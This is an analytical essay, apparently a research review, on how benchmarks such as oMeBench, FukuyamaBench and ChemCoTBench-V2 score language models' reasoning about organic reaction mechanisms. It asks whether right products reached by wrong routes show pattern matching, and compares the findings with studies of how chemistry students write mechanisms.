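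ChemDFM, a model trained on chemical literature, ranked last, with zero for both validity and total score. It produced no readable strings, which looks more like a failure to follow the requested format than support for Xu and Zhang's conclusion that such training teaches surface patterns. On ChemMechQA, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built from patent reactions, 44.2% of ChemDFM's molecules were valid, but it still got no pathway right, so better formatting alone wouldn't have been enough.

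Gemini's lead also calls for some caution, because Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the references. Experts corrected nearly all of them, but where two labels or two levels of detail were equally good, the draft's choice may well have survived. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats GPT-5 by 11 points on oMeBench. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 203 questions that chemists wrote themselves, mostly about organic chemistry, and there the two are level, at 21.2% and 21.5%. The two sets of questions differ, so this is only a hint that the oMeBench references favor Gemini.

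### Which errors cost the marks?

Xu and Zhang sorted the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, into categories. Unreadable or inconsistent structures made up 35.4% of them and missing steps 20.8%. Violations of valence or charge made up only 7.3%, so a program that checked only for these would miss most errors. The rest include misread conditions, attacks on the wrong atom and impossible geometry. Validity has since risen from 90.5% to 99.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so unreadable structures must now be a much smaller part of the problem.

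Some wrong structures are probably notation errors. Hu and colleagues asked models to convert compounds' common names into SMILES, which requires no reaction chemistry, and accuracy ranged from 29.4% to 56.6%. The reasoning models among them, which write out their reasoning before answering, got about 90% of simple questions about compounds' properties right, so a model can evidently know a good deal about a molecule and still fail to write its SMILES correctly. Hu and colleagues also report that performance on SMILES answers accounts for about 82% of the variance in the overall score, but some correlation is expected because those answers are part of that score.

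Models do worse on longer mechanisms. Xu and Zhang report that models could often reproduce two or three steps but frequently lost intermediates or rearrangements beyond five. Zhang and colleagues report ChemMechQA results for Graph2SMILES, a specialised model that turns a molecule's graph of atoms and bonds into text. It matched the whole reference pathway in 62.1% of reactions with one or two steps, 31.6% of those with three to five, and 11.2% of those with six to nine.

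Performance also depends on the type of step. On oMeBench, models handle additions and substitutions fairly well but struggle with rearrangements, pericyclic reactions and radicals. Xu and Zhang argue from this difference that the models rely on surface pattern association. But the difficult types are also less common, and a student who had seen few examples of them would have the same strengths and weaknesses.

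### Why do similar worked examples help so much?

In another experiment, Xu and Zhang put three solved reactions into the prompt. They either picked the reactions at random or chose those most similar to the test reaction, based on which structural fragments appear and disappear. The table gives the total score in each case.

| Model | Standard prompt | Three random examples | Three similar examples |
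|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | 5.1 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5 | 23.6 | 23.0 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 36.6 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.2 | 3.9 | 24.6 |

Random examples barely changed the scores, while similar examples raised them by about 20 points. The newer models gained about as much, with GPT-5.5 rising from 42.6% to 65.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 47.6% to 69.9%.

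The examples came from a pool of 2,508 invented reactions. Xu and Zhang abstracted 167 templates from the test reactions, and Gemini suggested different side groups, giving about 15 versions of each template. Xu and Zhang then removed exact copies and checked that no remaining pair had a similarity above 0.80. That check compares molecules, so it can miss reactions that share a mechanism, which is what a model needs to copy. In the closest pair they found, both reactions join the same phosphonate reagent to an aldehyde with the same base. The aldehydes differ only in that one is benzaldehyde and the other is benzaldehyde with a CF₃ group attached, so the steps should be the same.

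So the models may be working by analogy, copying the steps and changing the side group. Results for small models support this. Similar examples raised Qwen3-4B from 3.0% to 30.8% on what Xu and Zhang call in-domain reactions, but only from 3.8% to 6.0% on out-of-domain reactions. Llama-3-8B rose from 2.6% to 23.7% in-domain and from 2.9% to 4.8% out-of-domain.

The standard prompt may also leave out information that even a good chemist would need. A random example shows the output format, but not how finely the reference divides this particular reaction, which label it uses for an ambiguous step, or which base "Base" stands for. In the hydroxy-acid case, the model merged two steps under the standard prompt and matched the reference once it had examples. GPT-5's step-type accuracy rose from 51.9% to 66.3% with similar examples, and part of that gain could come from learning the benchmark's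 labelling conventions.

Copying seems to explain the small models' results better. Whether it also explains the large models' results is unclear, because Xu and Zhang report separate in-domain and out-of-domain results only for four small open models. The standard scores probably understate what strong models know about mechanisms, but the higher scores don't show that these models can work out a mechanism they haven't been shown.

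Xu and Zhang also trained small models on the pool. Under the standard prompt, Qwen3-4B rose from 3.2% to 18.2%, scoring 20.9% in-domain and 9.7% out-of-domain. The out-of-domain score is low but more than double the 3.8% before training, so some of what the model learned carried over. Adding a written explanation to every training step lowered the result slightly, to 15.5%. Asking small models to reason step by step, without training, didn't reliably help either.

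Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 55.1% with three similar examples in its prompt, while Xu and Zhang's trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 29.2% with the same help. Xu and Zhang make the headline claim that the two models are comparable, but they use Claude's score without the examples, which was 25.4%.

### FukuyamaBench

FukuyamaBench's 319 problems contain 1,997 elementary steps, about six per problem. Dang and colleagues found oMeBench's alignment unsuitable for these problems because language models tend to write coarser steps than the references contain, and workbook mechanisms often leave out obvious steps. They therefore compare only the checkpoints, which number 1,198 going by the published counts. A checkpoint can mark a change from one class of compound to another, such as from an aldehyde to an imine, as well as the bond changes already mentioned.

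Because only an exact pathway match counts, the Nazarov route without its ring closure would score zero instead of 43%.

Dang and colleagues set three tasks. Two ask the model to predict a route, once with the product given and once without it. The third asks it to predict only the next step from a correct intermediate. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded.

| Problem set | Model | Next step only | Route, product given | Route and product |
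|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fundamental | GPT-5 | 34.5% | 21.8% | 10.0% |
| A, fundamental | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 49.8% | 44.9% | 22.3% |
| B, around graduate level | GPT-5 | 24.3% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| B, around graduate level | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 42.9% | 20.6% | 7.8% |
| C, from research laboratories | GPT-5 | 17.7% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| C, from research laboratories | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 32.7% | 4.5% | 1.0% |

Dang and colleagues write that all models score below 5% on Set B, but their tables list Gemini at 7.8% and 20.6%. The text seems to be wrong.

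Even with the product in front of it, Gemini failed more than half of the basic problems.

Models do better with repeated attempts. Dang and colleagues sampled several routes per problem and estimated the chance that at least one of eight would match. On Set A, with the product unknown, allowing eight attempts raised Gemini's score from 22.3% to 39.7% and GPT-5's from 10.0% to 19.2%. That could be useful to a chemist who can recognise the right route among the eight, but the models still don't derive it reliably.

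Dang and colleagues also break down Gemini's results by type of step:

| Type of step | Number | Correct when predicting the next step | Correct within a full route, product unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proton transfer | 507 | 53.1% | 15.4% |
| Addition | 423 | 51.3% | 17.3% |
| Substitution | 272 | 43.8% | 9.6% |
| Pericyclic | 195 | 38.5% | 10.8% |
| Elimination | 325 | 35.4% | 1.5% |
| Rearrangement | 79 | 30.4% | 1.3% |

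Scores on rearrangements are low here, as on oMeBench. Scores on pericyclic steps are higher than that benchmark would suggest, and eliminations are almost absent from full routes. Dang and colleagues infer that many errors come from constructing a long route rather than from failing to recognise a single step. That is plausible, but the percentages count every elementary step, including those that a coarser route can reasonably leave out. Gemini may have merged some of the missing eliminations with neighbouring steps.

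### Small errors over a long route

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a route of *n* steps completely right with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 74% | 60% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 26% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 2% | 0.1% |

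A model needs about 89% accuracy per step to get half of its six-step routes completely right. Exact pathway matching is therefore much stricter than scoring with partial credit. A route with four of its five steps correct would earn most of the marks on oMeBench, depending on the weights, but none on FukuyamaBench.

Real results don't follow the formula closely. Set A has about three checkpoints per problem, so with a single-step accuracy of 49.8%, Gemini should match about 12% of routes. It matched 22.3% without being given the product and 44.9% with it. The main reason is probably that errors cluster. A model that got every step right in half of the reactions and every step wrong in the other half would score 50% on both steps and routes, however long the routes were.

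A model can also do better on whole routes than on single steps. On Set A, Qwen3-30B matched 6.9% of whole routes but predicted only 1.7% of single steps correctly, so some matching routes must have included steps it couldn't predict one at a time. Part of the difference may arise because the step task requires the exact elementary step, while the route task's checkpoints allow merged steps. Specialised models show a similar mismatch. *Mechanism-Level Chemical Reaction Simulation with Electron Bookkeeping Transformer* (Cao, Luo and Coley, 2026) reports that, on the full test set, its model did better than the rival model FlowER on single steps but worse on complete pathways.

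The most recent evidence on inherited errors comes from October 2026. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ChemArgus*, gave nine models competition-level chemistry problems, each a chain of questions that build on earlier results, and marked every answer point by point. The models worked under three conditions. They received the whole problem at once, or one question at a time with their own earlier answers, or one question at a time with the correct answer to the question before. These are the scores of four models that also received the problems' images:

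| Model | Whole problem | Own earlier answers | Correct earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.5% | 58.5% | 60.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.8% | 41.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 23.2% | 28.8% | 30.4% |

Replacing a model's earlier answers with correct ones is the most direct test of how far mistakes spread. This raised scores by at most 5.5 points in any of the 25 runs, and often by less than one. Asking the questions one at a time, without correcting earlier answers, raised them by up to 12.5 points. So models lost more from handling a long problem all at once than from building on their own mistakes.

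This doesn't carry over directly to mechanisms, because the problems cover chemistry in general and partial credit lets a model earn marks after a mistake, which scoring by exact pathway match doesn't allow. Comparisons between the models are also rough, because Claude ran in different software from the rest and GPT-5.6-Sol marked the answers that needed judgement, including its own.

### Valid alternatives and right products

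A sound route that differs from the reference loses marks on both benchmarks. On oMeBench, the Shapiro-like route to vinylcyclopropane would probably earn marks only for its first step. Its last step gives the correct product, but would earn no marks if the reference labels that step "proton elimination", as Xu and Zhang's description suggests, because the model called it a proton transfer. In two cases that Zhang and colleagues print, chemists preferred a model's route to the reference, but scoring by exact pathway match would count both as failures.

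It's also hard to know what a good score would be, because neither benchmark reports how chemists perform. On ChemInsight, a different benchmark, human experts scored only 36.3%, compared with 27.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. A score below 50% on difficult chemistry may therefore not be far below a human expert's.

Neither benchmark reports how often models get the product right on the same problems. oMeBench can't measure this because its prompt contains the product. One FukuyamaBench task requires the model to find the product, so that rate could be reported, but Dang and colleagues publish only the share of attempts in which the product and all the checkpoints match. Gemini fails 77.7% of Set A on that task. Some of those attempts may reach the right product after a wrong step and others the wrong product, but the published scores don't separate the two.

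## How far does a final-answer score overstate sound reasoning?

A final-answer score overstates sound reasoning by the share of all responses that give the right product but an implausible mechanism. Suppose 60 of 100 responses name the right product, and 15 of those 60 give an implausible mechanism. The final-answer score is 60%, but only 45% of the responses reach the right product by a sound mechanism, so the overstatement is 15 percentage points.

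The share of right answers that come with a failed route, here 15 out of 60, or 25%, is a different figure from the overstatement. If a weak model names 4 right products in 100, each by an impossible route, its score overstates sound reasoning by only 4 points, but the share is 100%. The overstatement is the figure needed to correct a benchmark score, while a chemist who has confirmed a product and wonders whether to believe the model's explanation needs the share of right answers with failed routes.

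Measuring either figure directly requires marking both the answer and the reasoning in each response. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) did this for physics in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, with the help of physicists and language models. Of 237 solutions, they judged 130 right and free of errors, 24 right but with an error, and 83 wrong. The error was substantive in only 2 of the 24. The final-answer score overstated sound reasoning by 10 percentage points, and 16% of solutions with right answers contained an error. If only substantive errors count, both figures fall to about 1%.

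For comparison, an automatic check of engineering solutions in *EngTrace* (2025) flagged arithmetic slips in 0.6% to 14.3% of five models' correct answers. Those rates depend partly on how much arithmetic each model writes out, and the check cannot detect a misstated rule.

### What two separate rates can show

The published results for ChemCoTBench-V2, the benchmark that Guo and colleagues present in *From Answers to States*, show how often models give right answers and how often their reasoning is sound, but not how often both occur together. The separate rates still put bounds on how far the final-answer score overstates sound reasoning.

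Suppose 60 of 100 responses are right and 50 have a sound route. Even if all 50 sound routes belong to right answers, 10 right answers are left over, and their routes must have failed. At the other extreme, all 50 failed routes could belong to right answers. The overstatement is therefore between 10 and 50 points. In general:

overstatement ≥ P(right answer) − P(sound route), or zero if that is negative

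overstatement ≤ the smaller of P(right answer) and 1 − P(sound route)

The lower limit holds because the responses that are both right and sound cannot outnumber the sound ones. It is exact when a route can be judged sound only if the answer is right, because those two counts are then equal.

### How ChemCoTBench-V2 checks the steps

The benchmark has 5,620 questions in 18 tasks, and Guo and colleagues ran eight models on it in May 2026. The tasks include counting rings, editing molecules, improving a drug-like property and predicting reactions. Few of these tasks involve anything like a full mechanism. The model fills in a template with a fixed series of entries, which Guo and colleagues call a trace. For a product prediction, the entries cover the reacting groups, the reaction type, a mechanism keyword, the product and the bond that forms.

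Guo and colleagues score each response separately on its final answer, on whether the model filled in the template properly, and on the chemistry of the entries. The average template score is at least 97% in every family of tasks.

The chemistry tests are of two kinds:

- Validity checks work without a reference trace. A program tests, for example, whether it can read the strings, whether the stated ring and atom counts fit the molecule, and whether charges balance.
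- Reference checks compare the entries with a stored trace. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the stored traces with the right answer in front of them.

For most tasks, a single wrong entry fails the whole trace.

In one validity failure, Qwen3.5 Plus had to replace a fluorine atom with a small nitrogen-containing ring. It closed the new ring with the digit 1, which was already in use elsewhere in its SMILES string. RDKit could still parse the string but found nine rings instead of the seven stated in the model's answer.

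The benchmark's example of a right product with a faulty trace also comes from this model. It filled in the template properly but named a different reaction type from the stored one. How serious that is depends on the label, because reaction types overlap. For example, a chemist can call the conversion of an amine and an acid chloride into an amide either an acylation or a substitution. Such a disagreement is a much smaller fault than the extra carbon in the pyrrole route.

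To test the program, Guo and colleagues had three chemists judge the steps of 300 traces. The program agreed with the chemists' majority verdict on 87.4% of steps, close to the 90.1% agreement among the chemists. But if the program wrongly failed 6% of sound steps, and these errors were independent, it would reject 27% of entirely sound five-step traces.

### Same molecule or different?

The largest gap that Guo and colleagues highlight is on SMILES equivalence, a task in which the model decides whether two SMILES strings represent the same molecule. Averaged over the eight models, 86.9% of answers were right, but only 29.9% of traces passed the reference checks. The final-answer score therefore overstates sound reasoning by at least 57 percentage points, or about two thirds of the right answers. The exact figure should be close to 57, because a trace can pass only if it ends in the right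 verdict.

Each question has only two possible answers, so guessing raises the score. The strings match in 157 of the 300 questions, so a model that always answered "same" would score 52%. If a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, it will guess right about as often as it guesses wrong. Wrong answers make up 13.1% of the total, so luck would explain about 13 of the 57 points and leave about 44 unexplained.

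Much of the gap may arise because the template requires the model to write each molecule's canonical SMILES exactly as RDKit would. Given two strings for ethanol, `OCC` and `CCO`, a model could rewrite both as `OCC`, see that they match and correctly answer "same". Its reasoning would be sound, but the trace would fail because RDKit's canonical form is `CCO`. For a large molecule, reproducing RDKit's choice by hand is very difficult, and a chemist would have no reason to try.

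An experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2 also suggests that failed traces can contain useful work. The model got 63.7% of these questions right without the template and 86.3% with it, although fewer than a quarter of its traces passed.

Models with similar final-answer scores can have very different reasoning traces. The table gives minimum figures under the reference checks for this task and for a task in which the model adds a group of atoms to a molecule.

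| Task | Model | Right answers | Passing traces | Minimum overstatement | Minimum share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 61.0% | 33.3 points | 35% |
| Same or different | GLM-5.1 | 93.0% | 20.7% | 72.3 points | 78% |
| Add a group | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 81.0% | 13.0 points | 14% |
| Add a group | GPT-5.2 | 69.3% | 17.0% | 52.3 points | 75% |

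In the second task, the template for adding a group also requires counts of rings and non-hydrogen atoms before and after the change. Across all models, most failures on this task are in these counts. GPT-5.2 probably drew many molecules correctly and then miscounted their rings or atoms, so its result is less alarming than it looks. Miscounting is a real error, but it doesn't suggest that the model misunderstood the chemistry.

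### Is the minimum 10% or 47%?

The choice of standard seems to matter a lot for Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on predicting products. The model answered 52.7% of these questions correctly. At least 10% of those correct answers must have had traces that failed the validity checks, and at least 47% must have had traces that failed the reference checks.

The benchmark combines three subtasks here, with 200 questions each. Guo and colleagues report percentages for each subtask, which convert to these counts for Gemini:

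| Subtask | Right answers | Traces passing validity checks | Traces passing reference checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main product | 140 | 99 | 100 |
| By-product | 66 | 76 | 66 |
| Product of the next elementary step | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Total | 316 | 285 | 166 |

The totals give minimums of 10% under the validity checks (316 − 285 = 31) and 47% under the reference checks (316 − 166 = 150). The difference comes almost entirely from the last subtask, where none of the eight models produced a trace that passed the reference checks. Gemini named the right product in 110 of these questions, so the zero passes in 1,600 attempts probably reflect a fault in the check, such as an entry whose wording no model could be expected to match. Without this subtask, the minimum is 20% under the validity checks and 19% under the reference checks.

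The two standards agree so well on the main product partly because the validity checks for this subtask also depend on the known answer. They require the exact reaction type, which a program cannot verify without knowing the right one.

Of the three subtasks, the one on elementary steps is the most relevant to mechanisms. On this subtask, Gemini and three other models each have as many right answers as traces that pass the validity checks. The two counts would be unlikely to match unless they came from mostly the same responses, so the final-answer score probably overstates sound reasoning only slightly here. However, the right product of a single step automatically has the right atoms and charge, which makes several of the checks easy to pass.

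The upper limits are much less informative, because with only the totals, the share of Gemini's right answers that had a failed trace could be nearly 100% under either standard. Calculating the limits for each subtask and adding them up narrows the range to 13–81% under the validity checks and 47–87% under the reference checks. The minimum can't serve as the exact value, because a trace on these subtasks can pass even when the answer is wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, passed the reference checks on 25.5% of by-product questions but answered only 23.0% correctly.

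Guo and colleagues list records of individual responses among their supplementary files. Counting the responses that have a right answer but a failed trace would replace these ranges with exact figures.

### When almost everything is valid

On other tasks, the result does depend on the standard used. In one, models rank three sets of reaction conditions by yield. They put the best set first 35.3% of the time, barely more than the third expected from random guessing. Yet 99.4% of their traces passed the validity checks, which mainly test whether a ranking is self-consistent. In one trace, DeepSeek-V3.2 compared every pair of conditions and combined its preferences without contradiction, but its ranking was the exact reverse of the order given by the measured yields of 37%, 48% and 68%.

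The final-answer score might not overstate sound reasoning at all on this task if the validity checks are the standard. The reference checks are stricter: 11.6% of traces passed them, and at least two thirds of right answers had a trace that failed. The reference checks give the more believable picture here, since most of the right answers were probably luck.

The same contrast appears with complete mechanisms. *UMR* (Shao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a language in which a model specifies how electrons move. A program carries out each step, checks that electrons and atoms balance, and returns an error message if they don't, so that the model can try again. Given all 319 FukuyamaBench problems with the products included, GPT-6.2 Astra submitted 306 routes. All of them passed the program's checks, but only 83 matched the reference at every checkpoint.

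None of the submitted routes failed the balance check, because the program had refused any step that didn't balance. The reversed-polarity route to tert-butanol would pass such a check too. Judged against the reference, 223 of the submitted routes (73%) failed. The model already had the products, so neither failure rate strictly measures how far a final-answer score overstates sound reasoning.

The 223 mismatches must include some sound alternatives, but nobody knows how many. If half were sound, the failure rate would drop from 73% to 36%.

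Results from a single attempt are also unstable. When GPT-6.2 Astra wrote its intermediates directly as SMILES, without the program, it matched the reference on 62 problems. With the program's help it matched 83, but only 33 problems were in both groups. The model therefore failed to match the reference with the program on 29 problems where it had produced a matching route without it.

In one mismatch, the grader was too strict but still caught a real mistake. Without the program, the model wrote that a step formed a carbon–carbon double bond but drew a single bond, which left two atoms with unpaired electrons. It also listed an unreacted starting material among the products of earlier steps, which interfered with the matching. The route scored zero out of three checkpoints. It missed one because of the wrong bond and probably missed the other two because of the leftover starting material.

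### Valid answers marked wrong

A benchmark can also mark final answers too strictly, which lowers the estimated overstatement. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are actually right and 60 routes are sound, so the score overstates sound reasoning by at least 10 points. If the answer key rejects 10 valid answers, the measured minimum falls to zero. If the step checks instead reject 20 sound routes, it rises to 30 points.

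A single-entry answer key works fairly well for predicting a reaction's product, because given reactants and conditions often produce one clear main product. It works badly for retrosynthesis, in which a model starts from the product and proposes reactants that could make it. Chemists can usually make a molecule in several ways, but the standard test set of about 5,000 products from patents typically lists one set of reactants for each, so exact matching marks any other set wrong, even if it would work.

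Zagribelnyy, Ilin and colleagues (2026), in *When Single Answer Is Not Enough*, propose a score called ChemCensor as a replacement. It rates a reaction from 0 to 5 by looking for precedents in US patents from 1976 to 2016:

1. A program identifies the atoms whose bonds change, together with their surroundings.
2. It searches the patent reactions for the same pattern of change.
3. It checks whether the other functional groups in the molecule, such as amines or esters, also occur in those precedents. These groups could interfere with the reaction.
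4. It gives a higher score when the precedent matches more of the surrounding structure, and zero when it finds no suitable precedent.

In one example, the recorded reaction joins a bromide to a tin compound. A specialised model proposed this reaction, the same coupling with a chloride in place of the bromide, and a different reaction that forms an amide bond. Exact matching accepts only the recorded reaction. ChemCensor scores the recorded reaction 5 and both alternatives 2, and its precedent for the chloride reaction comes from the same patent application as the recorded one. In another example, an alternative that exact matching rejects scores 4.

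Zagribelnyy and colleagues also generated 6.4 million reactions from about 3,000 templates, keeping only those with a ChemCensor score above zero. The median product had eight possible sets of reactants, and only 13.7% of products had a single set. Grading against one reference answer would therefore mark seven of the eight options wrong for a typical product. This somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some options differ only in whether the starting material is a chloride, a bromide or an iodide. A score above zero is also easy to achieve, since the lowest passing level compares little more than the reacting atoms and their immediate neighbours.

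A precedent doesn't prove that a reaction will work on a new molecule, and a sound reaction that no patent contains scores zero. Not every model does well even under the more lenient standard. The best of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 15 attempts per molecule averaged 3.38 for the patent products, but only 1.48 for 100 new molecules that Zagribelnyy and colleagues had selected as realistic targets.

Some mismatches result from record-keeping. Tran, Roh and Coley (2026), in *Quantifying the Failure Modes of Current One-step Retrosynthesis Models*, show a prediction that uses formaldehyde where the published reaction used trioxane, a ring of three formaldehyde units that chemists use as a formaldehyde source. The chemistry is the same, but exact matching rejects the prediction. They also found that three databases list different ingredients for the same reaction, which turns an amine into an azide. One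 includes the azide ion, another sodium azide, and the third neither. A model's answer could match one database and be marked wrong against the others.

A looser match can accept wrong predictions. One existing measure compares only the largest reactant, and Tran and colleagues show that it accepts a prediction whose smaller reactant is an aldehyde, although the reaction needs an amine in that position. They prefer to accept a prediction if it contains every recorded reactant, even if it adds others, and to report separately whether the model breaks the product at the right bonds.

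## Why is a wrong route taken as evidence of pattern matching?

A failed route behind a right product shows that the product score was too generous. It doesn't explain why the route failed. People who go on to conclude that the model was matching patterns rely on a further argument, which they seldom spell out:

1. The route is chemically impossible.
2. The route shows how the model got its product.
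3. Anyone who understood the reaction would not write such a route.
4. So the model got its product by matching patterns, without understanding the reaction.

The first premise is doubtful for the vinylcyclopropane route, which follows an established mechanism apart from one missing charge. The second would be false if the model reached its product another way and wrote the steps afterwards. The third applies to chemists and students as much as to models, so researchers can test it on people.

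Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Someone who doesn't understand a reaction can reach its product by a lucky guess or from a wrong theory that happens to work. On oMeBench, the prompt contains the product, so the model can also copy it.

### Who draws the conclusion?

Xu and Zhang infer pattern matching from a wrong route most directly. In their expert's view, the model that wrote the vinylcyclopropane route had captured only "surface-level reactivity patterns". They also write that language models "imitate the surface form of mechanism elucidation" and miss its causal logic.

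In their table of error types, they suggest more specifically that models may treat words such as "acid" and "base" as plain text, whereas a chemist would see that these words decide the mechanism. A researcher could easily test this by changing only the acid or base condition and seeing whether the route changes.

Dang and colleagues use the same contrast, but they base it mainly on low scores rather than on right products with wrong routes. Chemists name many reactions after their discoverers, as with the Shapiro reaction, and Dang and colleagues call such names "convenient but superficial labels". They argue that models trained to predict products through these labels lack "true chemical insight" and so struggle with reactions outside the familiar types. They say that training on mechanisms turns a "superficial pattern-matcher" into a reasoner.

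One of Dang and colleagues' own examples fits the description of pattern matching poorly. The problem was a Hofmann-style rearrangement, in which a carbon group moves from the carbonyl carbon of an amide to its nitrogen. Qwen3-30B mistook it for an ordinary hydrolysis of the amide, which looks like matching to a more common reaction. But they blame GPT-5's failure on "overly explicit ionic bookkeeping", which would mean that it followed the charges too closely rather than ignoring them.

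### What would count as understanding?

A teacher who says that a student understands how tert-butyl bromide reacts with water may mean only that the student can write the accepted three steps. By that standard, a student who had memorised the steps would pass, while one who knew that a carbocation forms but wrote a minus sign by mistake would fail.

The teacher may instead mean that the student can apply the mechanism to a reaction that the course never covered. For example, a student who knows why bromide leaves first can predict that `CC(Br)C1CC1`, a bromide next to a cyclopropane ring, will form the cation `C[CH+]C1CC1`. The student can then consider what the ring will do, although the tert-butyl example has no ring. Chemists value mechanisms largely for this kind of use. The experts surveyed in *From source to sink* (Bhattacharyya, 2013) named explaining and predicting the outcomes of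 reactions as the main purposes of mechanistic reasoning. *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks strategy-aware synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation* (2025) makes the similar point that an explanation of one reaction may also account for others, including some that nobody has yet observed.

A stricter test is to change the conditions so that the memorised steps don't contain the answer. If methanol replaces the water, the product should be the ether `COC(C)(C)C`. If the chemist adds a strong base such as ethoxide, the main product should be the alkene `C=C(C)C`, because the base pulls off a proton and bromide leaves.

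A student also needs to know more than which bonds change. The framework in *Resolving the complexity of organic chemistry students' reasoning* (2018) separates structural accounts of a step from energetic ones. This distinction matters for the reversed-polarity route to tert-butanol, because someone could correctly describe which bonds break and form overall without seeing that sending bromine away as `[Br+]` would require far too much energy.

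Whether the vinylcyclopropane route shows understanding depends on which of these meanings the grader has in mind. If understanding means stating the reference mechanism, the model failed. If it means stating some mechanism that works under the given condition, the model nearly passed, since "Base" could mean butyllithium. The route gives no evidence about how the model would handle unfamiliar reactions or changed conditions. It would have been informative to ask what forms if the chemist adds carbon dioxide at the end instead of water. A model that knew how carbanions react could give the carboxylic acid, whereas one that had only memorised the scheme for vinylcyclopropane would have no ready answer.

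### Knowing and doing

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a person knows, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. A slip of the tongue doesn't show that the speaker is ignorant of the grammar. The third premise conflates the two by treating one written route as a direct measure of what its writer knows.

A model may also be able to recognise a sound step but write a bad one when it has to produce the whole route itself. In *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks strategy-aware synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation*, five models judged possible next steps in a mechanism. Scores fell in some settings, but the best models could still tell good steps from incorrect alternatives.

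Notation causes some of these slips, in people as well as models. DeCocq and Bhattacharyya (2018), in *TMI (Too much information)!*, describe an earlier experiment in which more than 200 students had to predict the products when bromine replaces one hydrogen of methylcyclopentane. The usual line drawing of this molecule leaves out the hydrogens. The great majority of students found three products and missed the fourth, which forms in the highest yield. All the students who first redrew the molecule with every hydrogen shown found the fourth product, and no one else did.

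Omitting the square brackets from the vinylcyclopropane route was a similar mistake, but the students' mistake had a larger chemical consequence because they lost the main product. Both involved an important hydrogen that was not visible in the notation.

### "It gets me to the product"

*It gets me to the product* (Bhattacharyya and Bodner, 2005) is the best-known study of how people write mechanisms. Students in a first-semester graduate course in organic chemistry wrote mechanisms for reactions of two to four steps while thinking aloud, so the researchers could hear their reasons for each step. Bhattacharyya and Bodner chose reactions without the usual cues that bring a common mechanism to mind.

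The students mostly compared the drawings of the starting material and the product, then looked for steps that would remove the differences in atoms and bonds. They used little chemical theory to decide whether a step was likely. When asked to justify a step, they most often answered, "It gets me to the product."

Psychologists use the term means–ends analysis for this strategy of comparing the present state with the goal and then doing something that narrows the gap. It works in many areas, but in chemistry a step can bring the drawing closer to the product even though it would never happen in the actual reaction.

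One of the tasks shows what the students were missing. Bromine adds to dihydropyran, a six-membered ring with an oxygen next to a double bond, to give a trans product, with the two bromines on opposite faces of the ring, and a cis product, with both on the same face. The standard textbook mechanism for this kind of addition explains the trans product, which all the students accounted for. To explain the cis product, a student has to notice that the ring oxygen can share a lone pair with the neighbouring carbon, leaving a flat cation that bromide can attack from either face. Only the students who noticed this wrote an acceptable mechanism.

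The students could reproduce a familiar mechanism, but many got stuck when they had to trace the electrons in an unfamiliar one. Critics of language models use "pattern matching" in almost exactly this sense.

Bhattacharyya's *Trials and tribulations* (2014) reviews a decade of work documenting the same difficulties among undergraduates and even graduate students. Smith complains in *Priority and Selectivity Rules To Help Students Predict Organic Reaction Mechanisms* that many students either memorise mechanisms or construct them from the reagent and the product.

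### Arrows added afterwards

A finished page doesn't show whether a student drew the mechanism or the product first, so in 2012 Grove, Cooper and colleagues used software that recorded students' drawings and replayed them. At four points during a year of organic chemistry, the students had to predict products by drawing curved arrows. Houchlei, Bloch and Cooper (2021) summarise the results in *Mechanisms, Models, and Explanations*.

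On each occasion, 30% to 60% of the students drew no arrows for familiar reactions, although they had been asked to draw them. Of those who drew arrows, 15% to 20% added them after drawing the product, so the arrows played no part in finding the answer.

Students who used arrows were as likely as those who didn't to draw the right product of a familiar reaction. On a reaction they had not seen before, students who attempted a mechanism did better, but only 9% of the whole group reached a plausible product.

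These results weaken the second premise as it applies to people. Some students wrote routes that had no role in producing their answers, and only a recording could show which students had done so. The results are less clear for the third premise, because a student who already knows the product may leave out the arrows from lack of motivation rather than lack of knowledge.

### Right until the product appeared

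DeCocq and Bhattacharyya came closer to testing the third premise directly. They interviewed 24 undergraduates in the second semester of organic chemistry and asked them to draw a single step of a mechanism. The students first saw only the species that react in that step. Later in the interview they saw the same step again, along with the overall reaction and its product.

One task was the first step in the acid hydrolysis of methyl formate, `COC=O`. Students had to decide which of the molecule's two oxygens picks up a proton. The accepted answer is the carbonyl oxygen, giving `COC=[OH+]`, because the charge can then spread over several atoms. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Does students’ goal-oriented approach get in the way of better problem-solving strategies?*, 23 of the 24 students chose it when they couldn't see the product. Once they could, 22 of the 24 put the proton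 on the other oxygen, giving `C[OH+]C=O`.

The students changed their minds because the products included methanol. They reasoned that the methoxy group had to leave, so it needed a proton first. Their idea had some basis, since in the accepted mechanism this oxygen does gain a proton before methanol leaves. But that happens only after water has added to the carbonyl carbon, which is later than the students had placed it.

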